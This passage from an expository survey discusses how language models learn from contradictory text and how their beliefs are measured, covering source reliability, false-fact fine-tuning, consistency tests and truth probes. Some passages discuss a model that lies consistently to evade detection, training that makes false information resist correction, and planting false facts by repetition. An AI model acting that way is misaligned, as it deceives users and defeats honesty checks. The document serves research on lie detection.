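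A model sometimes favors the correct answer even when the error is consistent. The shortest rule in the second withdrawn experiment always added the same amount, yet the correct answer had a share of 55.6% against it. That rule spoiled only the first multiplication and left the rest of the working correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the difference. Another variant added checks that linked problems with a consistent false rule to other kinds of mathematics. Correct solutions won 60.5% to 70.9% of pairwise comparisons with the checks, and about half without them. This would make sense if an error is harder to sustain when it has to fit with other things the model has learned, but Krestnikov measured the effect only by the pairwise method.

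All these models are tiny by current standards, and nearly all the evidence comes from math problems. A model can compute the answers to such problems, so in principle it can check one line of a solution against another, but it has no comparable way to check where a person went to university. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models.

### Learning which sources are reliable

Documents also differ in where they come from. If a model could learn that some sources are usually right, it might favour their version of a claim even when other sources repeat a different one more often.

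Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Taken out of context* with GPT-3, a language model from 2020. They fine-tuned it on text in which two invented news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting descriptions of what 60 invented chatbots did. For 40 of the chatbots, the text also included descriptions with no source, which agreed with one outlet or the other. The researchers then asked the model what the other 20 chatbots did. It gave TechNews's description 98% of the time when the unsourced descriptions had agreed with TechNews on all 40 chatbots, 100% when they had agreed on 90% of them, 92% when they had agreed on 75%, and 60% when they had agreed on half.

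Both outlets described every chatbot, so frequency alone would not have favoured either outlet's descriptions. The model had to use what it had learned about the first 40 chatbots to choose between descriptions of the others. But it only had to recall a description, and early attempts to make it act like the chatbot that the better source described were inconclusive.

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, asked whether a source's past reliability also changes how a model learns from it later. They gave famous people meaningless aliases and fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on statements such as "xyz is Cleopatra", together with questions and answers about the aliases. Each statement was marked with one of two random strings of letters. Statements with the first string always matched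 the answers (for example, xyz was a queen in the answers), while those with the second never did.

The researchers then trained the model on statements about new aliases, without any questions or answers. Afterwards it answered questions about a new alias more accurately if the statement had carried the reliable string, even though it had predicted both kinds of statement equally well during training. The difference was small, and nobody has fully explained it. In one test, statements marked with a string new to the model had even more effect than those with the reliable string, which is not what we would expect if the model were simply learning which string to trust.

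In both experiments, reliability means agreement with the rest of the training text, and neither model had any other way to check a source. If most unattributed documents in a corpus repeated the myth about the Great Wall, a source that also repeated it would look reliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues similarly worry that conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings could make a bad source seem consistent. Learning about sources can therefore help a model extend a pattern of agreement from one subject to another, but whether this brings it closer to the truth depends on the documents that set the pattern.

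With ordinary training, larger models agree more with professional fact-checkers than smaller ones do. Bashlovkina and colleagues call this trusted source alignment, meaning a model's tendency to agree with trusted publishers on uncertain or controversial questions. The smallest of their PaLM-2 models did no better than chance and labeled 95% of the true claims false. The middle one had a balanced accuracy of 0.72. The largest correctly labeled 83% of the true claims and 77% of the false ones. These scores do not show why the larger models agreed more. A model might have learned that fact-checkers are reliable, it might have seen the same conclusion in many documents, or some of the false claims might have conflicted with other things it had learned.

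The wording of the question also affected the model's answers. The middle model rejected 33% of true claims when the question began "Is it true that…" and 44% when it began "I saw something today that claimed…".

### Recognising a good source without following it

In both experiments with artificial sources, a clear label preceded each statement. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, point out that models normally train on documents in no particular order and without source information, so they have to tell sources apart mainly by style. Their test (short for Synthetic Media Literacy) examines how models behave when sources are labeled. It puts the conflicting documents in the prompt, so it shows how a trained model uses sources, not how sources shaped its weights.

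The documents described invented government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources such as Encyclopaedia Britannica, Reddit and fan fiction, each with a web address. The instructions told the model to ignore untrustworthy sources. When a fan-fiction story was the only document with an answer, GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025, used it in 99.8% of cases instead of saying they did not know. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 71.3%. The models did much better when a Britannica article contradicted the story. GPT-4o then failed to give Britannica's answer in 24.3% of cases, and o3 in only 2.8%. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering generally did best.

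All the models could identify the better sources when asked, but they did not always act on this. In one case, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is not a factual source, then included in its summary a grant programme mentioned only in the fan fiction.

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 models on prompts containing conflicting information from invented sources. The models favoured governments and newspapers over individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse this preference.

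A model that answers wrongly in such a test may have misjudged the source, or it may have judged the source correctly and then ignored that judgement. Learn2Discern, a 2026 benchmark described in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), separates the two by attributing altered answers to real news sites with known reliability ratings. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends also varying a source's authority separately from how persuasively its claim is written, because a model that switches to the better source may otherwise just be easy to persuade. Both papers concern conflicts in the prompt. Nobody has yet shown how much a source's reliability affects what a model learns in training from the kind of text used for commercial models.

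### False claims late in training

Developers often continue training an existing model on newer documents. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) examined what happens to facts a model has already learned when the newer documents contradict them. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters and chose 52 facts, including that Paris is the capital of France and that the cheetah is the fastest land animal. For each fact they wrote a plausible false alternative, such as Marseille or the tiger. They then generated encyclopedia entries, news stories, forum posts and other texts that stated one version or the other, and trained the models further on these texts alone.

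When 10% of the new texts were false, the models gave the false answer in 5% to 9% of cases. At 50% false, they gave it in 27% to 33% of cases. When 90% or all of the texts were false, they gave it in more than 55% of cases, with a peak of about 64% in the largest model. The paper's abstract reports over 55% for the whole range from 50% to 100% false, but its detailed results do not support that figure at 50%. At every mixture, usually 25% to 35% of answers matched neither version, so the false answers mostly replaced correct ones and did not make the models more undecided.

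A model would often keep giving the correct answer through a long stretch of training and then switch within a short one. When the text was entirely false, a shift was visible after about 1,000 of roughly 12,000 training steps.

Churina and colleagues also checked which answer each layer's activations favoured, much as Pham and colleagues did with the invented biographies. In the model with 3 billion parameters and 36 layers, the change was concentrated in layers 25 to 36. After training on entirely false text, the correct and false answers had similar scores on average through the middle layers, but by the last layer the false answer led by 7.3, which makes its first token about 1,500 times as likely as the correct answer's. The lead was 4.5 with 90% false text and 1.5 with 50%. With 10%, the correct answer stayed ahead by 3 to 4.

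The layer at which the activations began to favour the false answer varied by fact. For the fastest animal, they favoured "cheetah" until about layer 28 and then "tiger". For a question about the zebra, they favoured the false answer from as early as layer 9.

To test whether the late layers mattered, the researchers copied activations from an uncorrupted version of the model into the corrupted one, at the last token of the prompt. This restored the preference for the correct answer in up to 56.8% of cases, and it worked best near the end of the network. The result is only weak evidence that the correct fact survives and the late layers override it, because activations in the last layers are already close to the answer, so copying them is close to copying the uncorrupted model's answer. The middle layers also favoured neither version on average, so they give little sign of a surviving fact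 for most questions.

The false answers also affected the models' other answers. Asked to justify the claim that helium has atomic number 4, one model said that helium has four protons, when it has two. After longer training, the models kept the false answers, but their explanations broke down into repetition. When the researchers asked in Russian about facts they had altered in English, correct answers also became less common, though the models more often gave an answer that matched neither version.

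Churina and colleagues use "belief" to mean a model's preference between two answers. Measuring that preference is enough to show that repetition can reverse something a model had learned from a much larger corpus. However, the conditions were extreme, because the later training contained only versions of 52 facts. Developers normally update models with far more varied text, so we can't tell from these mixing ratios how many false articles it would take to change a commercial model's answer. Researchers who deliberately plant false facts rely on the same kind of repetition.

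### What this means for the four claims

The myth about the Great Wall resembles Krestnikov's consistent errors, since people who repeat it all make the same claim. Those results give no reason to expect a model to reject the myth just because it is false. The model could still learn the correction if corrections are more common or come from sources that agree with the rest of the corpus. The myth also conflicts with other documents about the wall's width and the distance to the Moon, which might make the model less likely to learn it, as the linked checks did in Krestnikov's experiments. The experiments on training included nothing like debunking articles, which state the myth before denying it, because each text gave only one version.

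On the claim "Moderate drinking lengthens life", both sides are consistent and can cite official reports, so neither the pattern of errors nor the standing of the sources clearly favours one side. How often each side's view appears in the training text probably matters more here. Later training could also shift the model's answer if it included many articles about one side's latest report, even if the scientific dispute had not changed.

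When documents disagree about Sherlock Holmes, the surrounding text usually shows which version to expect. In a detective story he lives at 221B Baker Street, while a history of the street would include no such house. A model can therefore learn both versions, much as Krestnikov's models learned when to expect a predictable error. How often each version appears in the training text matters most when a prompt gives no clue.

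Dates help a model reconcile reports that call Angela Merkel Chancellor with newer ones that name someone else. Without dates, the 16 years of reports that call her Chancellor may outweigh the newer ones. Repeating the newer reports at the end of training could correct this, but the documents in the original corpus are usually in no particular order.

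## Belief as a stable answer across prompts

Churina and colleagues call a model's preference between two answers a belief, but that preference can depend on the wording of the question. Under a stricter proposal, a model believes a claim only if it affirms the claim however the question is worded, answers related questions consistently with it, and accepts what follows from it.

This demands more than Schwitzgebel's test, which checks only whether a model consistently states the claim when asked directly. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021), an early attempt to measure belief in the stricter sense, checked whether models gave the same answer to paraphrases of a question and whether they accepted the consequences of facts they had already accepted. Such tests need only a model's answers, so researchers can run them on commercial models whose activations are private.

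### Kinds of consistency

The simplest test is to repeat one prompt. A model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so its answers to the same prompt can vary. Researchers call agreement among the answers self-consistency. Each repetition should be a separate conversation, because earlier answers can affect later ones. *From Drift to Coherence* describes models whose probabilities changed erratically at first and settled only later, as researchers kept asking for more answers.

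Paraphrase consistency is agreement between a model's answers to different wordings of the same question. It is hard to test because a new wording can change the question. For example, "Is the Great Wall visible from space?" is not a paraphrase of "Is the Great Wall visible from the Moon?", since low orbit is also in space.

Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, put an irrelevant sentence on the same topic before each question and left the question unchanged. For example, before asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, they remarked that an artist might release an EP in any year. They then compared 30 answers a model gave with such sentences to 30 it gave without them. On a set of hard factual questions, right answers had higher consistency scores than wrong ones in about 82% of comparisons, averaged over 16 models. Repeated sampling scored 79% and paraphrasing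 77%, where 50% is chance. On high school statistics, all three methods scored between 55% and 60%, and the models gave stable wrong answers to many of the questions.

Logical consistency is consistency between a model's answers about different claims, as in Ward and colleagues' questions about birds and blackbirds. They scored only the cases in which the model accepted both premises. A model that said yes to everything would therefore get full marks, so their second test, on reasoning backwards from a denied conclusion, is a useful complement. Claude Instant 1.2 was the most coherent model, and larger models were not reliably more coherent than smaller ones.

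Finally, whether a model keeps its answer when someone disagrees depends partly on how deferential it is, whatever it believes. *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* proposes that, on average, a model should not give in to disagreement more often when it is confident than when it is unsure. Both stubborn and deferential models can meet this standard.

### Seven yeses and three noes

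Suppose a researcher asks a model whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, using ten different wordings once each, and gets seven yeses and three noes. The model might have a credence of 0.7 in the claim. It might have two stable answers, each triggered by certain wordings. Or it might have no belief about it.

The researcher should first check that the answers really differ. Hua, Tang and colleagues tested seven models with 12 prompt templates in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) and found that much of the models' apparent sensitivity to wording came from the scoring. For instance, rigid answer matching marked correct answers wrong because they used a synonym. If the three "no" answers are real, further questions can help distinguish the explanations.

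| Further test | Credence of 0.7 | Two stable answers | No belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask each wording 100 times | About 70 yeses for every wording | Nearly all yeses for some wordings, nearly all noes for others | Any pattern |
| Try new wordings | Still about 70% yes | Predictable from some feature, such as the word "myth" | Unpredictable |
| Ask whether the wall is invisible from the Moon | About 30% yes | The opposite of whichever answer the wording triggers | No fixed relation; perhaps 70% yes again |
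| Ask whether any man-made object is visible from the Moon | At least 70% yes | Yes whenever the wording triggers a yes about the wall | No fixed relation |

The first test splits the variance of the answers. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, and 70% of all answers are yes, the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. All of this variance lies within each wording if the model has a steady credence of 0.7, and between wordings if it has two stable answers and the wording determines which one it gives. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) makes a similar split, between sampling uncertainty and paraphrase uncertainty. A researcher who collects only one answer to each wording cannot separate the two. *Brittlebench* (2026), which also separates out the difficulty of each question, therefore treats its main estimate of the effect of wording as an upper bound.

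The sampling settings also matter. Many experimenters make the model always choose its most probable token. A model that gave "yes" a probability of 0.7 under every wording would then say yes every time, so three noes in ten answers would show that the wording affected the answer.

Steady sampling rates alone don't establish a credence. A person who is 70% sure says "probably" each time, rather than "yes" seven times out of ten. A model that says yes 70% of the time might just have a habit of agreeing, so the table also includes the opposite claim and a consequence. If the wall is visible from the Moon, then some man-made object is, so a coherent model must give the consequence at least as high a probability as the original claim. Asking the model for a number helps less. In tests by Wu and colleagues, models' reported confidence was almost useless for telling their right answers from their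 wrong ones.

If a model has two stable answers, each might belong to a separate set of beliefs. If the model says yes under some wordings, but says under every wording that the wall is a few metres wide and the Moon is about 384,000 kilometres away, its yes looks like a stock phrase. If those other answers also change with the wording, the model seems more likely to have two sets of beliefs.

### Testing an answer through its neighbours

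Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show in *Illusions of Confidence?* how little self-consistency can reveal. They found 995 questions that Qwen3-30B answered correctly 30 times out of 30. After they added misleading material to the prompts, the model got 33.8% right. For example, it always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but switched to Jacob Palis after reading that six other AI agents had given that name.

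Their alternative, Neighbor-Consistency Belief, also counts how often the model answers questions about related facts correctly. These include things one would need to know first, logical implications, and facts on the same theme. For a target question and m neighbours, the score is

S = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

where p is the share of correct answers to the target question and p₁ to pₘ are the shares for its neighbours. If a model always gets the target right, and gets four neighbours right in 100%, 90%, 80% and 50% of attempts, its score is 0.36^(1/4), or about 0.77. A single neighbour that it never gets right brings the score down to zero.

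Xu and colleagues built 2,000 such questions, with about eight neighbours each, and tested four models. They kept only the questions a model had always answered correctly, and compared the 35% with the highest scores to the 35% with the lowest. In one stress test, the model saw other agents give a wrong answer or discuss true facts about a wrong candidate. In another, it read misleading material attributed to sources ranging from social media to academic papers. The table shows how far accuracy fell in the test with other agents, with a single misleading item.

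| Model | Fall for high-scoring facts | Fall for low-scoring facts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16.0% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 17.6% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 11.3% | 22.6% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 18.7% | 28.3% |

Answers that look equally stable on one prompt can therefore differ in how well they hold up under interference, and the neighbours help predict which will hold up. The prediction is far from perfect, since interference also degraded answers about the high-scoring facts. Larger versions of Qwen2.5 showed much the same gap as smaller ones.

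Giving way isn't always a sign of weak belief, however, because other people's answers are evidence. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and a model has a credence of 0.99 in the right one. Six independent witnesses, each right 70% of the time, then all give the wrong one. The odds fall from 99 to 1 to 99 × (0.3/0.7)⁶, or about 0.61 to 1, which is a credence of 0.38, so a rational believer would change its answer. The other agents in the experiment were not independent witnesses, but a model need not assume they weren't.

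The score is also of limited use for contradictory training text because it counts only correct answers. A model that firmly believed the myth about the Great Wall would score zero. To measure belief in a false claim, a researcher would have to count the answers that fit the claim instead. Some neighbours are also only loosely connected to the target, since someone can believe that Viana held the post while knowing nothing else about his career. Xu and colleagues describe their score as a proxy for robust belief, and nobody has yet compared it with human judgements of genuine understanding.

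Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, do not require the belief to be true. Their measure asks how well a claim holds up against the other things a model accepts or leaves open. A model might give "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" the same high probability, but also find "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. Its belief about Oslo is then more fragile. The stability of a belief p is

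γ(p) = (number of statements x for which Pr(p | x) > t) / (number of all statements x)

where x ranges over the other statements that the model does not reject, Pr(p | x) is the probability of p given x, and t is the lowest probability of any statement that counts as one of the model's beliefs. A belief that stays above t on 352 out of 400 such suppositions has a stability of 0.88.

Dies and colleagues estimated these probabilities from the activations of 12 models. The typical stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities but only 0.71 for the uses of medicines. A belief's probability alone explained less than half of the variation in its stability. They then paired beliefs of similar probability and had a simulated user challenge each one three times. The less stable belief moved more, on average, in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, but the differences were small and statistically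 clear in only 11 of the 30. A high credence can thus be fragile, and perhaps a credence of 0.7 can be steady, so credence and stability need to be measured separately.

### Consistency as a conversation grows

Models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and each sentence becomes part of the text from which they continue. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's beliefs stay consistent as that text gets longer. When a question has only one right answer, a model may change its answer because it has solved the problem or made a mistake, which makes consistency hard to separate from ability. The paper therefore uses multiple-choice questions in which every option is correct, so that a change of answer can't be due to a failure to find the right one.

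Increasing model size alone did not improve consistency. Further training on code and mathematics did, but the models trained this way also made more logical errors. Tsujimura and colleagues conclude that consistent belief and surface consistency do not necessarily go together. A good score on Ward and colleagues' blackbird questions may therefore be weak evidence of how a model behaves over a long chain of reasoning.

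A model's stated opinions can shift a great deal over a conversation. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports a 54.7% shift in GPT-5's stated beliefs after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety. Grok 4's political views shifted by 27.2% after it read texts from the opposing side. Moral and political views may be easier to change than beliefs about capital cities. Even so, a researcher who asks each of the ten questions about the Great Wall in a new conversation learns only how the model answers at the start of a conversation.

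### Comparing "true" and "false" framings

Counting yeses and noes depends on how a model responds to questions. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, instead measure how probable a statement is after two different introductions, such as "The following statement is factually true:" and "The following statement is factually false:". Their score for a statement y is

E(y) = log q(y | true) − log q(y | false)

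where q is the probability that the model gives to the statement after each introduction. They divide the score by the number of tokens and average it over five pairs of introductions. If the logarithm per token is −2.0 after "true" and −2.3 after "false", the score is 0.3.

The subtraction is meant to remove influences that have nothing to do with truth. A statement made of common words, or one that many documents repeat, is probable after either introduction, and whatever raises both logarithms equally cancels out. Srey and colleagues prove that the more the errors in the two logarithms have in common, the smaller the possible gap between the model's estimated probabilities of truth and the actual frequency of true statements. Under simplifying assumptions, the gap is at most

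(s / 2√2) × √(1 − ρ)

where s is the standard deviation of each error and ρ is the correlation between them. With perfectly correlated errors, the gap disappears. Whether real errors are correlated in this way is, they say, an empirical question.

Their experiments suggest that some of the error cancels. They tested models with up to 14 billion parameters on true and false statements in eight languages. The probability after "true" alone ranked a true statement above a false one in 63% of comparisons, and the contrast did so in 69%. The contrast reached 78% in English but only 58% in Hindi. Asking the model whether the statement was true and comparing the probabilities of the two answers worked about as well on average.

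The method can at best remove the effect of how often a statement's words appear, not the effect of how often documents present the statement as true rather than false. The Moon claim should score low, since many articles introduce it as a myth. No such articles exist for an equally false claim that nobody has corrected. For "Moderate drinking lengthens life", the score may largely reflect how many authors in the corpus take each side.

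The score also has to be converted into a probability before it can be read as a credence. Srey and colleagues add the logarithm of the prior odds that a statement is true, then apply the function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) to the sum z. The researcher has to supply the share of such statements that are true, which sets the prior odds. A score of 0.3 becomes 0.57 if that share is half, but 0.13 if it is only a tenth.

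### Errors, inconsistent people and pretence

A consistent error passes every one of these tests. Wu and colleagues warn that a model can be consistent and still wrong, and Dies and colleagues point out that a wrong judgement that resisted all evidence would be highly stable. This counts against using stability as a test of truth, but an account of belief should allow for false beliefs. If a model affirms the myth about the Great Wall in every wording, and its other answers about the wall and the Moon fit the myth, it is reasonable to say the model believes it.

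The requirement may also seem too strict, because people are inconsistent as well. Xu and colleagues modelled their test on Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people went along with a group's plainly wrong answers. We don't conclude that Asch's participants had no beliefs. A single dissenter made them less likely to conform, and a single agent with the right answer likewise helped the models. Perfect coherence is too much to ask, because in the study by Dies and colleagues, at most 0.21% of the pairs of statements measured for any model and subject met the study's conditions exactly, though most needed only small adjustments.

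Defenders of the account can reply that consistency comes in degrees, and so does belief. They can also point out that people often correct their inconsistencies when asked to think again, and that models sometimes do too. When Xu and colleagues asked Qwen3-30B to reconsider its answers, the fall in accuracy for its low-scoring facts shrank from 28.8% to 16.0%. But nobody has shown how much consistency belief requires, and *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions* (2025) finds that a model whose confidence matches its accuracy is not reliably more consistent in other respects.

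A consistent lie is a more serious problem for lie detection. A model that lied to every user about the Great Wall could give the same false answer however the question was worded, and adjust its related answers to match. Developers can also train for stability directly. Xu and colleagues taught a model 100 new facts and trained it to give the same answers whatever text came before the question. It then got 60.6% right under stress, compared with 33.4% for the better of two ordinary methods. They acknowledge that someone could use the same training to make false information resist correction.

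One reply is to question the model when it has no reason to pretend. The MASK benchmark, a test of honesty, compares what a model says under pressure with its answers to neutral questions, and checks that the neutral answers agree with one another. This exposes pretence only if the model answers the neutral questions sincerely. Ward and colleagues found that in some contexts models mirrored the truthfulness of their own earlier answers, so one false answer may lead to others that fit it.

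Someone who defines belief only by behaviour could accept that a pretence the model never drops is a belief. A perfectly consistent liar would then be impossible by definition. Anyone who thinks such a liar is possible needs evidence besides the model's answers, such as its activations.

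## Belief as an internal representation of truth

A model that lies consistently could pass every test of its answers, so some researchers look for beliefs in a model's activations. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to scanning people's brains while they consider a claim and inferring from the scan alone whether they believe it.

### How a linear probe works

The usual tool is a probe, which a researcher builds in four steps:

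1. Write statements on several topics, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country", and label each one 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.
2. Run each statement through the model and record the activations at one token in one layer, as a list of numbers h.
3. Find a list of weights w and a number b that bring p = sigmoid(w·h + b) as close as possible to the labels.
4. Test the probe on statements about a topic that its training set did not include.

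Most researchers record the activations at the last token, because those at earlier tokens can't reflect the whole sentence. In step 3, w·h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into one between 0 and 1. Suppose a model had only two activations, and the best fit was w = (2, −1) and b = 0. A statement with activations (1.5, 1) would get sigmoid(2), or 0.88, and one with (0.5, 2.5) would get sigmoid(−1.5), or 0.18. The weights w define a truth direction, since moving the activations in that direction raises p. The probe takes only the activations as input, not the statement's words, and fitting it doesn't change the model.

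A probe trained only on statements about cities might learn something about cities rather than about truth, so it needs to be tested on a new topic. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell introduced a test of this kind in 2023, with more than 6,000 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann repeated it on Meta's LLaMA 30B. (Both teams used small neural networks as probes instead of the linear formula.) On topics absent from the training statements, the probes classified between 69% and 83% of statements correctly.

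### Finding a direction without labels

Researchers can only label claims that they can judge themselves. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method that needs no labels, called contrast-consistent search. It turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x+) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x−). Exactly one text in each pair is true. The method subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe cannot simply tell the two words apart. It then looks for the linear probe with the smallest average value of

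(p(x+) − (1 − p(x−)))² + min(p(x+), p(x−))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving every text 0.5, so the second term adds 0.5², or 0.25, to the loss for such a pair. If the probe instead gives every text 0, the second term is zero but the first is 1. A pair scored 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and a pair scored 1 and 0 has a loss of zero.

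Across five models and ten sets of questions, the method was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. In a test that bears more directly on lying, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy on that model's activations went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The activations therefore still separated right answers from wrong ones when the model's answers became less accurate. Most of the other models were not misled by such prompts, so this evidence comes from one model.

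The method does not identify which side of the direction is "true", so Burns and colleagues chose the side that gave the higher accuracy. Its probabilities are not credences either. As *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* explains, a pair scored 0.6 and 0.4 has a loss of 0.16, while one scored 0.99 and 0.01 has a loss of only 0.0001. The search therefore pushes every pair towards 0 and 1, even when the model is uncertain.

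### Properties that coincide with truth

The main objection to probes is that they learn to predict labels, and properties other than truth could produce the same labels. Training a probe requires settled claims that the model has probably learned, as does applying the accuracy criterion. Nearly all the true ones are also widely believed, easy to verify online, accepted by scientists and stated in textbooks. If truth and popular belief agree on 980 of 1,000 test statements, a probe that detects only popular belief can score 98%. High accuracy therefore doesn't show which property the probe has found.

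Researchers can remove some of these coincidences. They could add common errors, such as the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, to separate truth from popular belief. But on those statements, truth still coincides with what scientists accept. Separating those would require claims that scientists are wrong about, which nobody can label reliably. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that better data can eliminate some of the alternatives but not all. Mistaken labels add to the problem, because a probe that tracks popular belief will match them better than one that tracks truth. For instance, Azaria and Mitchell's scientific facts include the statement that humans have five senses, which is not clearly true.

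A contradictory corpus makes the objection more pressing. If every document were correct, a model that tracked what documents assert would also be tracking the truth. When documents disagree, the model predicts them better if it tracks which authors believe what. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) suggests that it would be useful for a model to represent the beliefs of different political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people. Any of these representations could be mistaken for a truth direction, since a person's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth.

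One explanation of how truth directions arise gives further reason for concern. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained very small models on invented texts, each pairing two subjects with attributes, as in "France's capital, Paris; Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ, both attributes in a text were correct, and otherwise both were random. A model that can tell from the first pair whether the text is reliable can predict the second attribute better. If there are very many possible attributes, this reduces its average loss by

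H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

which is 1 bit when half the texts are true and 0.08 bits when 99% are. The models first memorised the usual attribute of each subject. Later they developed a direction that separated true texts from false ones. It came from comparing the memorised attribute with the stated one. When the two matched, their contributions partly cancelled out, and a later step in the computation then made the next prediction more confident.

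In this experiment, the "correct" attribute is the one that appears most often with its subject. The wrong attributes were random, unlike a common myth, which people repeat in the same form. If the wrong texts had agreed with one another, the model would have learned under the same pressure to recognise two groups of texts. If both groups had been equally common, nothing in the training would have marked one of them as truthful, just as nothing favoured the true algebra over Krestnikov's consistent false rule.

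It is less certain that real falsehoods cluster in the same documents. Ravfogel and colleagues found that pairs of events from the same news article were both marked "certainly false" about twice as often as expected by chance. But those labels record whether an event took place, so a cancelled flight would be marked "certainly false" even in an accurate report.

A direct test would compare false claims that people once widely believed with false claims that hardly anyone ever believed. A probe that reads truth should score both equally low. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) built such pairs to study personas. One of their once-popular claims is that a "luminiferous aether" carries light waves. They caution that their probes may track coherence, or how likely a statement is to appear in text, instead of belief.

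### Two early tests that went badly

Levinstein and Herrmann also tested their probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" in place of "The earth orbits the sun". The ranges in the table cover three layers of the model.

| Topic | Original statements | Negated statements, no negations in training | Negated statements, some negations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
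| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

For the last column, they trained new probes on the original versions of the test statements and on negated statements about the other topic. Even then, the probes did little better than chance. A probe that ignored "not" and judged only whether the rest of the sentence was true would get negated facts right about 18% of the time. The scores of 37% to 41% lie between that and chance, so the probes had partly learned something that correlates with truth only in affirmative sentences.

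Contrast-consistent search did no better on the same sentences, with an accuracy of 50% to 57%. It usually kept its loss low by detecting which sentence of a pair contained the negation, a difference that subtracting the averages was meant to hide. In the last layer, it gave affirmative sentences an average score of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, although about half of each were true.

Farquhar and colleagues proved that probes that don't track truth can always achieve the method's lowest possible loss. Take any yes-or-no property of questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters, and let H be 1 if a question has the property and 0 otherwise. A probe with p(x+) = H and p(x−) = 1 − H has a loss of (H − H)² + min(H, 1 − H)² = 0, the lowest possible. The proof shows only that such probes can exist, so the team also tested which probes the method finds in practice.

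Farquhar and colleagues took film reviews, added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, and looked for directions in the activations of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. The method no longer identified positive reviews better than chance, and many of its probes identified the added word perfectly. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead of whether the review was positive. Farquhar and colleagues point out that these probes may only have detected whether her word matched the proposed answer. That explanation does not fit a further experiment, in which Alice always misclassified texts about companies because she disliked capitalism. The prompt did not give her answer to the final question, yet almost half of the probes predicted it. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting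 values.

Both tests used models that are now old, and neither shows that models lack a truth direction. According to Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, later research explained earlier failures on negation by showing that models represent truth in two dimensions instead of one. But the proof about the loss still holds. Farquhar and colleagues expect that adding more consistency requirements would not solve the problem, because a simulated character's beliefs can satisfy those too.

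### Statements that are neither true nor false

An ordinary probe has to place every statement somewhere between true and false, even if the model has learned nothing about it. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) adds a third category. It defines a model as treating a claim as true if the model's knowledge supports the claim strongly enough, as false if it supports the denial strongly enough, and as neither if it supports neither strongly enough.

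They wrote statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words, with and without "not". For the third category they invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Their method trains three classifiers, which separate true statements, false statements and statements in the third category from everything else, and combines them into three probabilities. It uses every token in a statement because the sign of truth might appear before the last token. It can also return more than one label when the evidence is unclear.

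Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad compared methods on 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. Two-way probes often confidently classified the invented statements as true or false, even in a version that could abstain. The new method did better and transferred better to other subjects. Its directions for "true" and "false" were not opposites. They scored 1.93 on a measure of the dimensions they spanned together, which runs from 1 to 2 and would be 1 for opposites. A statement can therefore score low for truth even if the model does not represent it as false.

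This matters for lie detection, because a model that has no view of a claim is not lying when it asserts it. However, a claim can lack support for different reasons. A model's training text contains nothing about Staakess but a great deal about whether moderate drinking lengthens life. By the paper's definition, the claim about drinking could also fall in the third category if its support is evenly divided, but the classifier learned that category only from invented names. It might therefore respond to unfamiliar words and miss a real dispute.

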